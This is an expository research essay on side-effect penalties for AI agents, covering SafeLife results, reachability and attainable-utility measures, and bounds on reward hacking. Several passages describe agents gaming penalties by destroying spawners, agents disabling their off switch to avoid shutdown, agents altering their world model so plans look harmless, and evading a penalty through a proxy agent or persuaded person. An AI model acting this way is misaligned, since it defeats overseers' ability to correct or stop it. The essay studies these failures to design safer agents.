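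The averages also solve the spinning fan problem. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. If the agent leaves this pattern one step ahead of or behind the baseline, the two boards differ in four squares, but the average densities are identical and the score is zero. The agent's own position does not affect the score either, because the benchmark's safety score counts only green cells.

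Unlike an occupancy penalty, however, the score covers the 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, not the time when it was working. An agent that tears down a green pattern and rebuilds it before finishing scores zero, whereas an occupancy penalty would include the time the pattern was missing.

### Can one long run stand in for many?

Each set of densities comes from a single run. The method therefore assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time a square is alive in one long run is close to the probability that it is alive across many possible runs. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that boards without an agent easily satisfy this, since their patterns either settle down or keep regrowing over far fewer than 1,000 steps. The small board also rules out rare structures that travel and leave debris behind.

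The assumption fails when accidents are irreversible. If a cat has an even chance of breaking a vase early in the run, the vase is either whole for almost all of the 1,000 steps or broken for almost all of them. Neither run resembles the average, and two runs without a robot could differ as much as a run with a destructive robot differs from one without. To use the measure in a house, the designer would have to average over many separate runs.

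Randomness adds noise even when the assumption holds. In a level with no random elements, two runs without the agent match exactly, so the distance between them is zero. With spawners, the distance is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells. A normalised score of about 0.1 for yellow cells therefore means no detectable damage. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of boards, so lowering it to 0.01 would take 100,000 boards.

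### What the first agents did

The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type, on a grid of 26 by 26 squares, and the agent must finish at least half of its task before it can leave. Wainwright and Eckersley trained small neural networks on randomly generated levels, then had them play each benchmark level ten times. Some agents had no penalty. The others lost $\lambda$ points for every cell that changed from its starting value and got the points back if they restored it. The agent and its goal cells were exempt. Wainwright and Eckersley chose this starting-state penalty partly because it needs no simulator, though they did not expect it to work well on changing boards.

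The table gives average results as fractions of the most that was possible in each level. Damage is the earth mover's score.

| Task and measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still levels: performance | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Green damage | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, still levels: performance | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
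| Green damage | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Create patterns, with spawners: performance | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Green damage | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Yellow damage | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners: performance | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Green damage | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yellow damage | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

In still levels, the penalty at $\lambda = 1$ reduced green damage by 30% to 40% with little loss of performance. Heavier penalties mostly made the agents stop pursuing the task. The results varied widely from level to level, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for green damage, so small differences in the table mean little.

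Spawners reversed part of this. Without a penalty, agents removing patterns left yellow damage at the noise level of 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it rose to 0.91, almost the maximum, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. The starting state had no yellow cells, so the agent lost points for every new one. Agents in these levels therefore cleared the new cells away, and in an otherwise empty region they preferred destroying the spawners to letting them work. This is interference, on a board far larger than the sushi belt. Yellow damage was low at $\lambda = 1.5$, but those agents completed only 1% of their task.

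In a navigation task, agents could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that would recover. Agents without a penalty reached the exit in 64% of runs, with green damage of 0.62. Even with a penalty of just 0.1, agents reached the exit in only 6.7% of runs, and green damage was about the same, at 0.65.

### Why the measure stayed out of training

Wainwright and Eckersley say that researchers should use the earth mover's score only for testing. An agent trained on it would learn to do well on that score, and nobody could tell whether it had learned to avoid side effects in general. They also rule out any training penalty that treats cells differently based on colour, such as a penalty for touching green cells but not yellow ones. The agent is supposed to learn for itself that green patterns are harder to restore.

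This is a good reason to keep a test separate from training, but it does not show that the distance would make a bad penalty. A version that treated all colours alike would follow the rule, and researchers could test it on another kind of damage. The need for simulation is a more practical obstacle. Recording 1,000 future boards after every action would take about a million simulated steps in a 1,000-step episode, and would require a simulator that a real-world agent does not have. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that agents could learn an approximate simulator.

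In 2021, Lindner and colleagues proposed building a penalty on Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single histories. They knew of no existing penalty that did this. The SafeLife score comes close, but it is a test rather than a penalty.

In later work on SafeLife, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a second, "safe" agent only to avoid side effects, using a signal that SafeLife provides at each step. The main agent's reward was its task reward minus the distance between its action probabilities and the safe agent's, measured by either Jensen–Shannon or earth mover's distance. The results roughly matched those of subtracting SafeLife's signal directly from the reward, and a safe agent trained on one task could restrain agents on other tasks. However, SARL's penalty compares the agent's actions with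 those of a learned reference policy and doesn't use a distance between states.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) retested the starting-state penalty while studying agents with an attainable utility penalty. The starting-state penalty again kept side effects low in still levels, but agents earned less reward. In levels with spawners, agents with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

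In October 2020, Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* invited entries to a contest, which Weights & Biases hosted with version 1.2 of the puzzles. That announcement is still the latest post on Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page. No published work seems to have trained an agent with the distance between SafeLife's densities as its penalty. The scores from 2019 and 2020 come from small networks and are a poor guide to how well current agents would play. The incentive to destroy spawners, however, comes from the starting-state penalty, and a more capable agent would probably destroy them more efficiently.

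## Should the penalty also count states that could still be reached?

Suppose a robot works in a house with a hall, a kitchen and a study, and neither the robot nor the baseline policy ever enters the study. The robot locks the study and drops the only key down a drain, so nobody can use the room any more. If the state records only which room the robot is in, its occupancy has not changed, so an occupancy penalty is zero.

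Adding the door to the state helps only partly. An occupancy penalty then counts all the time the door is locked, but a robot that shuts the door and leaves it unlocked gets the same penalty, because both robots move the same share of time into states that the baseline never enters. Occupancy gives more weight to changes that last, but it doesn't distinguish changes that nobody can reverse from those that could be reversed but aren't.

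Several side-effect penalties address this by comparing what the agent could still do with what it could have done from the baseline state.

### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the study has a reachability of 0.9 from the hall, which is one step away, and 0.81 from the kitchen, which is two steps away. Once the key is gone, both figures are zero. Without discounting, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to $y$, so slow routes count as much as fast ones.

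Write $s$ for the actual state and $s'$ for the baseline state. The simplest penalty is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s; s') = 1 - R(s; s')$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault magnitude insensitivity. Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

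$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

A room with two vases has four possible states, since each vase can be whole or broken. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both vases leaves only one reachable state and raises the penalty to 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

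The difference matters in a gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. A score that the agent never observes subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

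When Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties here, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty. Relative reachability scored close to the maximum of 1. Unreachability fails because the agent cannot restore the starting state after taking either route. It can push the box back from the right, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

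The problem comes from including the agent's own position in the state, as it did for occupancy penalties. If the state recorded only the box's position, the push to the right would be reversible, and undiscounted unreachability would pass the test. It would still fail on tasks that require an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

People care about more than which states are reachable, so Turner and colleagues generalised the idea in 2019. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other tasks it might have to do. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary task $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that task. The agent trains on

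$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The true reward need not be in the set. Turner and colleagues argue that an action that damages the prospects for many goals probably damages them for the right goal too.

The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, starts from the reason side effects matter: we may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. Once the vase is broken, no later task can put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives a bonus for possible second tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to goal $i$, the bonus for that goal is proportional to

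$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

The agent gets full credit if it can reach the goal at least as fast as it could from the baseline state, and no extra credit for being faster. In a deterministic environment, the credit it loses on each goal is $\max(\gamma^{N_i(s')} - \gamma^{N_i(s)}, 0)$, which is the relative reachability penalty, so the two methods create the same incentives.

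All these measures except unreachability fit a general form that Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over sources of value, $V_x$ is how much value the agent could obtain from $x$, and $w_x$ is a weight. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, and $f$ counts only losses. For attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary rewards, and $f$ is the absolute value.

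Applying $f$ to each source before adding up the results prevents a new option from cancelling out a lost one. Empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future, does not prevent this. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which the belt then destroys. The agent may have as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could fail to penalise breaking the vase.

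### Counting the tenth vase

Relative reachability only partly fixes magnitude insensitivity. A room with ten vases has 1,024 states, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. Breaking the first vase therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

Random auxiliary rewards have the opposite fault. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough to go to the best state it can reach and stay there. With $m$ reachable states, the best reward averages $m/(m+1)$. The first breakage cuts the reachable states from 1,024 to 512, which hardly lowers this average because 512 states are about as likely as 1,024 to include a very good one. The last breakage cuts them from 2 to 1, which lowers the average from 2/3 to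 1/2. The table shows how much each breakage adds to the penalty, measured from a room where all ten vases are whole and without the scaling denominator.

| Measure | First vase | Fifth vase | Tenth vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Attainable utility, random rewards | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| Attainable utility, one reward per vase | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

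Only the last row treats the vases equally, and the designer had to know that vases matter to get that result. Both groups expected to need some knowledge of this kind in practice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those skills as the auxiliary tasks when the robot gets a more ambitious job.

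### One policy or the best of many

These measures have a close mathematical connection to occupancy. If an agent reaches $y$ after $N$ steps and stays there, it spends a discounted share $\gamma^N$ of its time in $y$. So wherever the agent can stay put on arrival,

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi\, \mu_\pi^x(y)$$

where $\mu_\pi^x$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$ starting from $x$. Reachability is the largest occupancy of $y$ that any policy could achieve. Krakovna and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in an appendix on large state spaces. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write attainable utility in a similar way. They collect the occupancies of all the policies available from a state into a set, and the value of a reward is the best that any member of the set achieves:

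$$V_r(x) = \max_\pi \sum_s \mu_\pi^x(s)\, r(s)$$

(They omit the factor $1-\gamma$.) An occupancy penalty therefore compares two points, the occupancies of the agent's policy and of the baseline, whereas a penalty on options compares two sets of points, one containing everything the agent could still do from its actual state and the other everything it could still do from the baseline state.

The comparison becomes exact if we consider every reward between −1 and 1. The largest loss of attainable value is then the greatest distance from any occupancy available from the baseline state to the agent's set, measured by the sum of absolute differences. This follows from a standard result about convex sets, and neither literature on penalties seems to use it. Practical methods average the loss over a few rewards instead of taking the largest, so they can miss the loss of options that none of those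 rewards depends on.

Two points can be close when the sets are far apart, as in the locked study, and the opposite can also happen. A robot that plays loud music all night and stops at dawn has spent hours in states the baseline never enters, but it can still reach every state as easily as before. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that if the agent can get from each of two states to the other within $k$ steps, then for any reward between 0 and 1, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the maximum possible value. With $k = 3$ and a discount factor of 0.97, that is about 9%. A penalty on changes in the agent's options is therefore small for anything the agent could quickly undo, however unpleasant it is in the meantime.

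### Results in gridworlds

The 2019 study by Turner and colleagues used five small gridworlds, including the box and the vase belt. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect. In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, independently for every state, and the agent learned their values over 6,000 episodes. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time.

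| Method | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase belt | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Without a simulator | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
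| Losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

Every penalty protected the box and the person, so the penalties differed only on the three tests of bad incentives. Relative reachability was at a disadvantage on these because it used an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences. The study is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or rewards.

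Perhaps the most surprising result is that the agent needed only five random auxiliary rewards to protect the box. If attainable values for different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number of rewards before finding one that protected it. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values are correlated across goals, although these gridworlds have only dozens of states.

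The results also show that the method inadvertently penalises the agent for reaching its goal, because doing so ends the episode and reduces the agent's attainable reward on every other task to zero. The scaled penalty for finishing is exactly $\lambda$, so the agent never finishes when this weight is above 1.

The future-tasks experiments added harder puzzles with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task requires irreversible changes. The shortest routes push the boxes against walls. The agent considered a sample of ten possible future tasks at a time. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode. "Reversibility bonus" means a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

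| Method | Vase in the path | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility bonus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus worked only where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. Once a coin is gone, the agent loses the bonus and has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The neural network version removed 88% of the side effects in the vase world but only 65% in the largest puzzle.

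Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight on the bonus more realistically than in their 2018 study, where they tuned it using the hidden score. This time they based it on the task reward, which a real designer could observe. They used the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

### Results in SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states. Random rewards for individual states would be far too hard to learn, so they had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a neural network to compress what it had seen into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each position, then 3.9 million steps on its real task with the penalty. During this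 last phase, the researchers gradually raised the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent learned the task before the penalty became heavy.

The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects are damage to green patterns, measured by SafeLife's earth mover's score.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
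| Create patterns, still levels, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create patterns, still levels, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns, still levels | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. The reduction was largest on the task the researchers had used to tune their settings. They also tested agents on the same eight levels the agents had trained on. When agents trained on more levels, side effects generally increased, though every version of the penalty still did better than no penalty.

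It is less clear why the method works. In the small gridworlds, more auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one reward worked well but four or eight worked worse, which surprised the researchers. Replacing the compressed number with a random combination of pixels cut side effects by 48% in levels with spawners but did little elsewhere. If attainable values were as strongly correlated as Turner and colleagues suspect, the choice of auxiliary reward should have mattered less than it did. They also suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, since agents with the penalty sometimes learned faster. Such guidance would explain the higher rewards but would have little to do with preserving options.

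### Losses only, or all changes?

Penalising an agent for gaining options seems odd. If the study is already locked and the robot finds the key, unlocking the door is an improvement, yet an absolute measure penalises it as much as locking the door. Counting only lost options would avoid this.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in attainable value as well as losses, because an agent can gain by disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent predicts that people will shut it down unless it acts. After shutdown it can achieve nothing, so its attainable value on every auxiliary task is zero. Disabling the switch raises all these values. A penalty on losses alone therefore allows it, while a penalty on absolute changes counts it as one of the largest changes the agent could make.

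The experiments support this argument. Krakovna and colleagues used a gridworld in which the episode ends early unless the agent disables a switch. With an inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. Turner and colleagues' loss-only agent failed the same test with a stepwise inaction baseline, so changing the baseline does not solve the problem.

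The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. In the original off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped in a corridor and can press a button to prevent this. A stopped agent stays in its square until the episode ends. Krakovna and colleagues report that their finding does not hold in that version. A test in which shutdown ends the episode may therefore be weak evidence about a robot that remains in place after people switch it off.

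Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all changes can hold the agent back from improving things. The more recent method from Tong and colleagues counts only harmful changes, but the argument about the off switch applies to loss-only penalties in general.

A designer could instead count only losses and treat shutdown separately, for example by excluding tasks that depend on the agent staying on. The penalty would then apply to disabling the switch in the example above only if doing so reduced something else the penalty measures, such as people's ability to stop the agent. The standard measures don't include that ability, because they all concern what the agent itself can do.

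### Cost, chance and states that never recur

Exact relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states, which means about a million pairs for the room with ten vases and a trillion for a room with twenty. Attainable utility needs only one value function per auxiliary reward. In SafeLife, using it raised the computing time per trial from six GPU-hours to eight. But a learned value function can be wrong, and Overman and Bayati list the need for optimal value functions among the method's main limits. Their variant replaces the value functions with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts the penalty weight as it runs.

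A harder problem is that the exact state of a real room never recurs. The clock on the wall has moved, the dust has settled differently, and no policy can bring back this morning in every detail. Every past state is then unreachable whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version that gives credit for getting close:

$$R_\delta(x; y) = \max_\pi\, (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\delta(s_t,\, y)}\big]$$

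Here $\delta$ is a distance between states. Being in exactly the right state scores 1, and being far from it scores almost 0. If only exact matches count, the formula reduces to ordinary reachability. Someone still has to choose $\delta$, which means deciding how much a changed clock matters compared with a broken vase, as with the ground distance in the earth mover's distance.

Relative reachability and future tasks also stop being equivalent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that from the baseline state a future task succeeds in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. The agent earns the future-tasks bonus only if both it and an imaginary agent starting from the baseline state succeed. Their outcomes are independent, so an agent that stays at the baseline collects $0.25\gamma$ on average. If the agent first makes its own success certain, it collects $0.5\gamma$.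 It can double its bonus by acquiring more control than it would have at the baseline, even without a task. Relative reachability compares the two agents' average success and ignores gains, so it creates no such incentive here. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the future-tasks method avoids interference in worlds without chance, but they leave the general case open.

Naiff and Goel add that a real agent has to compute these quantities from its own imperfect model of the world. As the model improves, what the agent counts as a large impact may drift away from what we would. The agent also has an incentive to change the model so that its plans appear harmless. Naiff and Goel consider these problems as important as the choice of baseline or measure, and found very little research on them.

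### Is preserving options the right aim?

There is a principled argument for keeping options open. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe a game in which the agent does not know its true reward at first. At each step, a person reveals it with probability $p$, and from then on the agent pursues it. Until that happens, the agent does best by maximising

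$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the rewards the agent considers possible, and $V_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward $R$ that it could still collect from $s$. The second term is a bonus for being able to achieve many possible goals.

The formula also suggests a weight. If the designer expects to correct the agent after about 100 steps, $p = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, permanently losing one point per step under every possible reward lowers $V_R$ by 100 and the objective by 1. That is about as much as losing one point of ordinary reward at every step until the correction.

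The result supports less of the existing methods than it appears to. Turner and colleagues rewrite the objective as a penalty relative to what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. But that baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so removing it would not change the best policy. In this objective, gains count as much as losses, and gains on one possible reward can cancel losses on another. The agent would therefore take the sushi from the customer if the sushi were useful for enough possible tasks.

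This is because the game assumes that the person announces the reward but does nothing else that affects the world, so there is no customer to interfere with and nobody who might need the study. The researchers warn that when people share the environment, an agent that maximises its own options may prevent them from correcting it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) makes the related objection that the future-tasks method and attainable utility preservation protect only the agent's own options. Suppose the robot locks the study but keeps the key. If unlocking the door takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.9, the study's reachability from the hall falls only from 0.9 to 0.81 for the robot, but the people in the house can no longer get in at all.

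The usual reply is that an action that reduces the agent's options often reduces other people's too. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody else can use it either. When the agent's options and other people's aren't linked in this way, the designer could instead measure how much value other people can attain. Turner and colleagues cite an existing method that does this for another agent in the same environment. But doing it for people would require a model of what they can do and might want.

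Preserving options is also worryingly similar to seeking power. Turner, Smith and colleagues define an agent's power as its average attainable value over many possible rewards. They prove that in a wide range of environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, often by avoiding shutdown. Penalising gains as well as losses is meant to counter this. But in the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes attainable utility preservation as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says the work offers no reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

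The penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, which is one gap. Naiff and Goel summarise an argument by Armstrong that an agent can get round a penalty on gains by building a second agent to act for it. The second agent's abilities don't count as the first agent's, provided the first doesn't control it. Persuading a person to do the work would have the same effect. A penalty on losses doesn't have this loophole, but it lets the agent gain power directly. A powerful enough agent could cause great disruption while still being able to reach every state it could reach before.

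An advantage of occupancy penalties is that, if the state records the condition of the house, they count a locked study whether the robot, a second robot or a persuaded visitor locked it. However, they do not distinguish a locked door from one that is merely shut, as a reachability penalty does. A designer could subtract both penalties, using the same reference policy as the baseline for each, but would have to set two weights.

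## What does the penalty guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return, assuming that the proxy and true rewards are correlated over the states the reference policy visits. The proof also gives a formula for the penalty weight.

### Which rewards count as proxies

If a designer trains an agent on the opposite of the true reward, the true reward will fall, but few people would call that reward hacking, because the training reward was never a reasonable proxy. A definition of reward hacking has to separate reasonable proxies from unreasonable ones. Laidlaw and colleagues consider earlier attempts too strict. Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy nobody can hack has to equal the true reward up to scaling. Other work limits how far the two rewards can differ in any state, but in the traffic example the gap grows without limit once a car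 blocks the ramp for good.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose a reward. They picture ordinary behaviour and pick something that goes with what they want, such as the average speed of traffic. To make this exact, standardise both rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_b, R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde Z = \frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_b, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}$$

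Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The proxy is $r$-correlated if the average of $Z\tilde Z$ under the reference policy is $r$, with $r$ above zero. Under this definition, either reward can take any value in states the reference policy never visits.

A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_b, R)$, and a proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it is reward hacking. The reference policy's return is a natural threshold, since a designer whose agent falls below it would have done better to keep the reference policy. The definition is therefore relative, so an agent counts as reward hacking if it falls just short of an excellent reference policy, but not if it barely improves on a poor one.

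Rewards learned from data can also meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$ if its mean squared error, over the reference policy's states and actions, is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the correlation is at least 0.8. The usual formula for the error of a linear prediction gives a slightly better bound of $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, or about 0.89.

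### The theorem and its proof

Let $G$ be the agent's gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde G$ be its gain in proxy return, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. For every policy that keeps to states and actions the reference policy visits, the theorem states that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)}\right)$$

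The proof looks at $W = \tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. By the return identity, the agent's average of $W$ is $\tilde G - rG$. The reference policy's average of $W$ is zero, so we can subtract it without changing anything:

$$\tilde G - rG = \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_\pi - \mu_b\big)\, W = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\mu_b}} \cdot \sqrt{\mu_b}\; W$$

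The second form multiplies and divides by $\sqrt{\mu_b}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first factor add up to $\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)$, and those of the second add up to the average of $W^2$ under the reference policy. Since $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ both have variance 1 and correlation $r$, that average is

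$$1 + r^2 - 2r \cdot r = 1 - r^2$$

So $\tilde G - rG$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and solving for $G$ gives the theorem. The term $1-r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't explain. Only this share needs a penalty, because the rest can't mislead the agent.

To turn the bound into a training objective, multiply it by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and drop the reference policy's proxy return, which the agent cannot change. What remains is the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with the weight

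$$\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The weight falls slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

The four-state example, where every action penalty failed, illustrates the theorem. With a correlation of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, doubling the chance of entering the trap raises the proxy return by 0.033 standard deviations but adds a penalty of 0.063. The agent therefore prefers the reference policy, which is the better choice because doubling that chance would have lowered the true return by 0.033. Longer horizons hardly change these numbers.

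### A worked case

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the agent's occupancy has a χ² divergence of 0.25 from the reference policy's, and its proxy return is 0.4 standard deviations higher. The theorem gives

$$G \ge \frac{0.4 - \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.25}}{0.8} = \frac{0.4 - 0.3}{0.8} = 0.125$$

The true return must therefore have risen by at least an eighth of a standard deviation, whatever the true reward is. The first 0.3 of the proxy gain does not count towards this guarantee, because an agent that moved this far from the baseline could have gained that much just by exploiting errors in the proxy.

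Dividing by $r$ seems to suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't. For the same policy, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the bound from 0.125 to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-r^2}\big)/r$, which is 0.25 here and shrinks as the correlation falls. (One sentence in their paper describes the bound as decreasing in $r$, but this ceiling increases with $r$.)

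### The worst true reward that fits

The theorem could be slightly stronger. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), by Liu, Sun and Zheng, sets the problem up as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the true reward under which that policy scores lowest. The adversary can choose any reward with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy, all measured under the reference policy. The method is called max-min because the agent maximises its return in this worst case.

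The adversary's best choice has a closed form. Writing $\rho$ for the density ratio, and again using standardised rewards, it is

$$Z^* = r\tilde Z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\rho - 1 - \tilde G \tilde Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}}$$

The first term keeps the correlation at $r$. The second makes the reward lower wherever the agent goes more often than its proxy gain can account for. The agent's return under this reward gives a new bound:

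$$G \ge r\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}$$

In the worked case this is $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.6 \times \sqrt{0.25 - 0.16} = 0.32 - 0.18 = 0.14$.

The agent's shift in occupancy can be drawn as an arrow of length $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 0.5$, and the standardised proxy and true rewards as arrows of length 1. A correlation of 0.8 means that the two rewards point about 37° apart. The shift is also about 37° from the proxy, because the proxy gain is 0.4 and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. At worst, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, about 74° from the shift, and the true gain is $0.5 \times \cos 74° \approx 0.14$. At best, it points in the same direction as the shift, and the true gain is 0.5.

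The table keeps the correlation at 0.8 and χ² at 0.25.

| Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, original theorem | Guaranteed true gain, max-min | Largest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.125 | −0.115 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both bounds always become positive at the same proxy gain, $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee that exactly the same policies are free of reward hacking. They agree at this point because the Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact when the true gain is zero, though it is loose otherwise. The four-state example is a worst case, so the max-min bound there equals the true loss, −0.033, while the original theorem gives −0.037.

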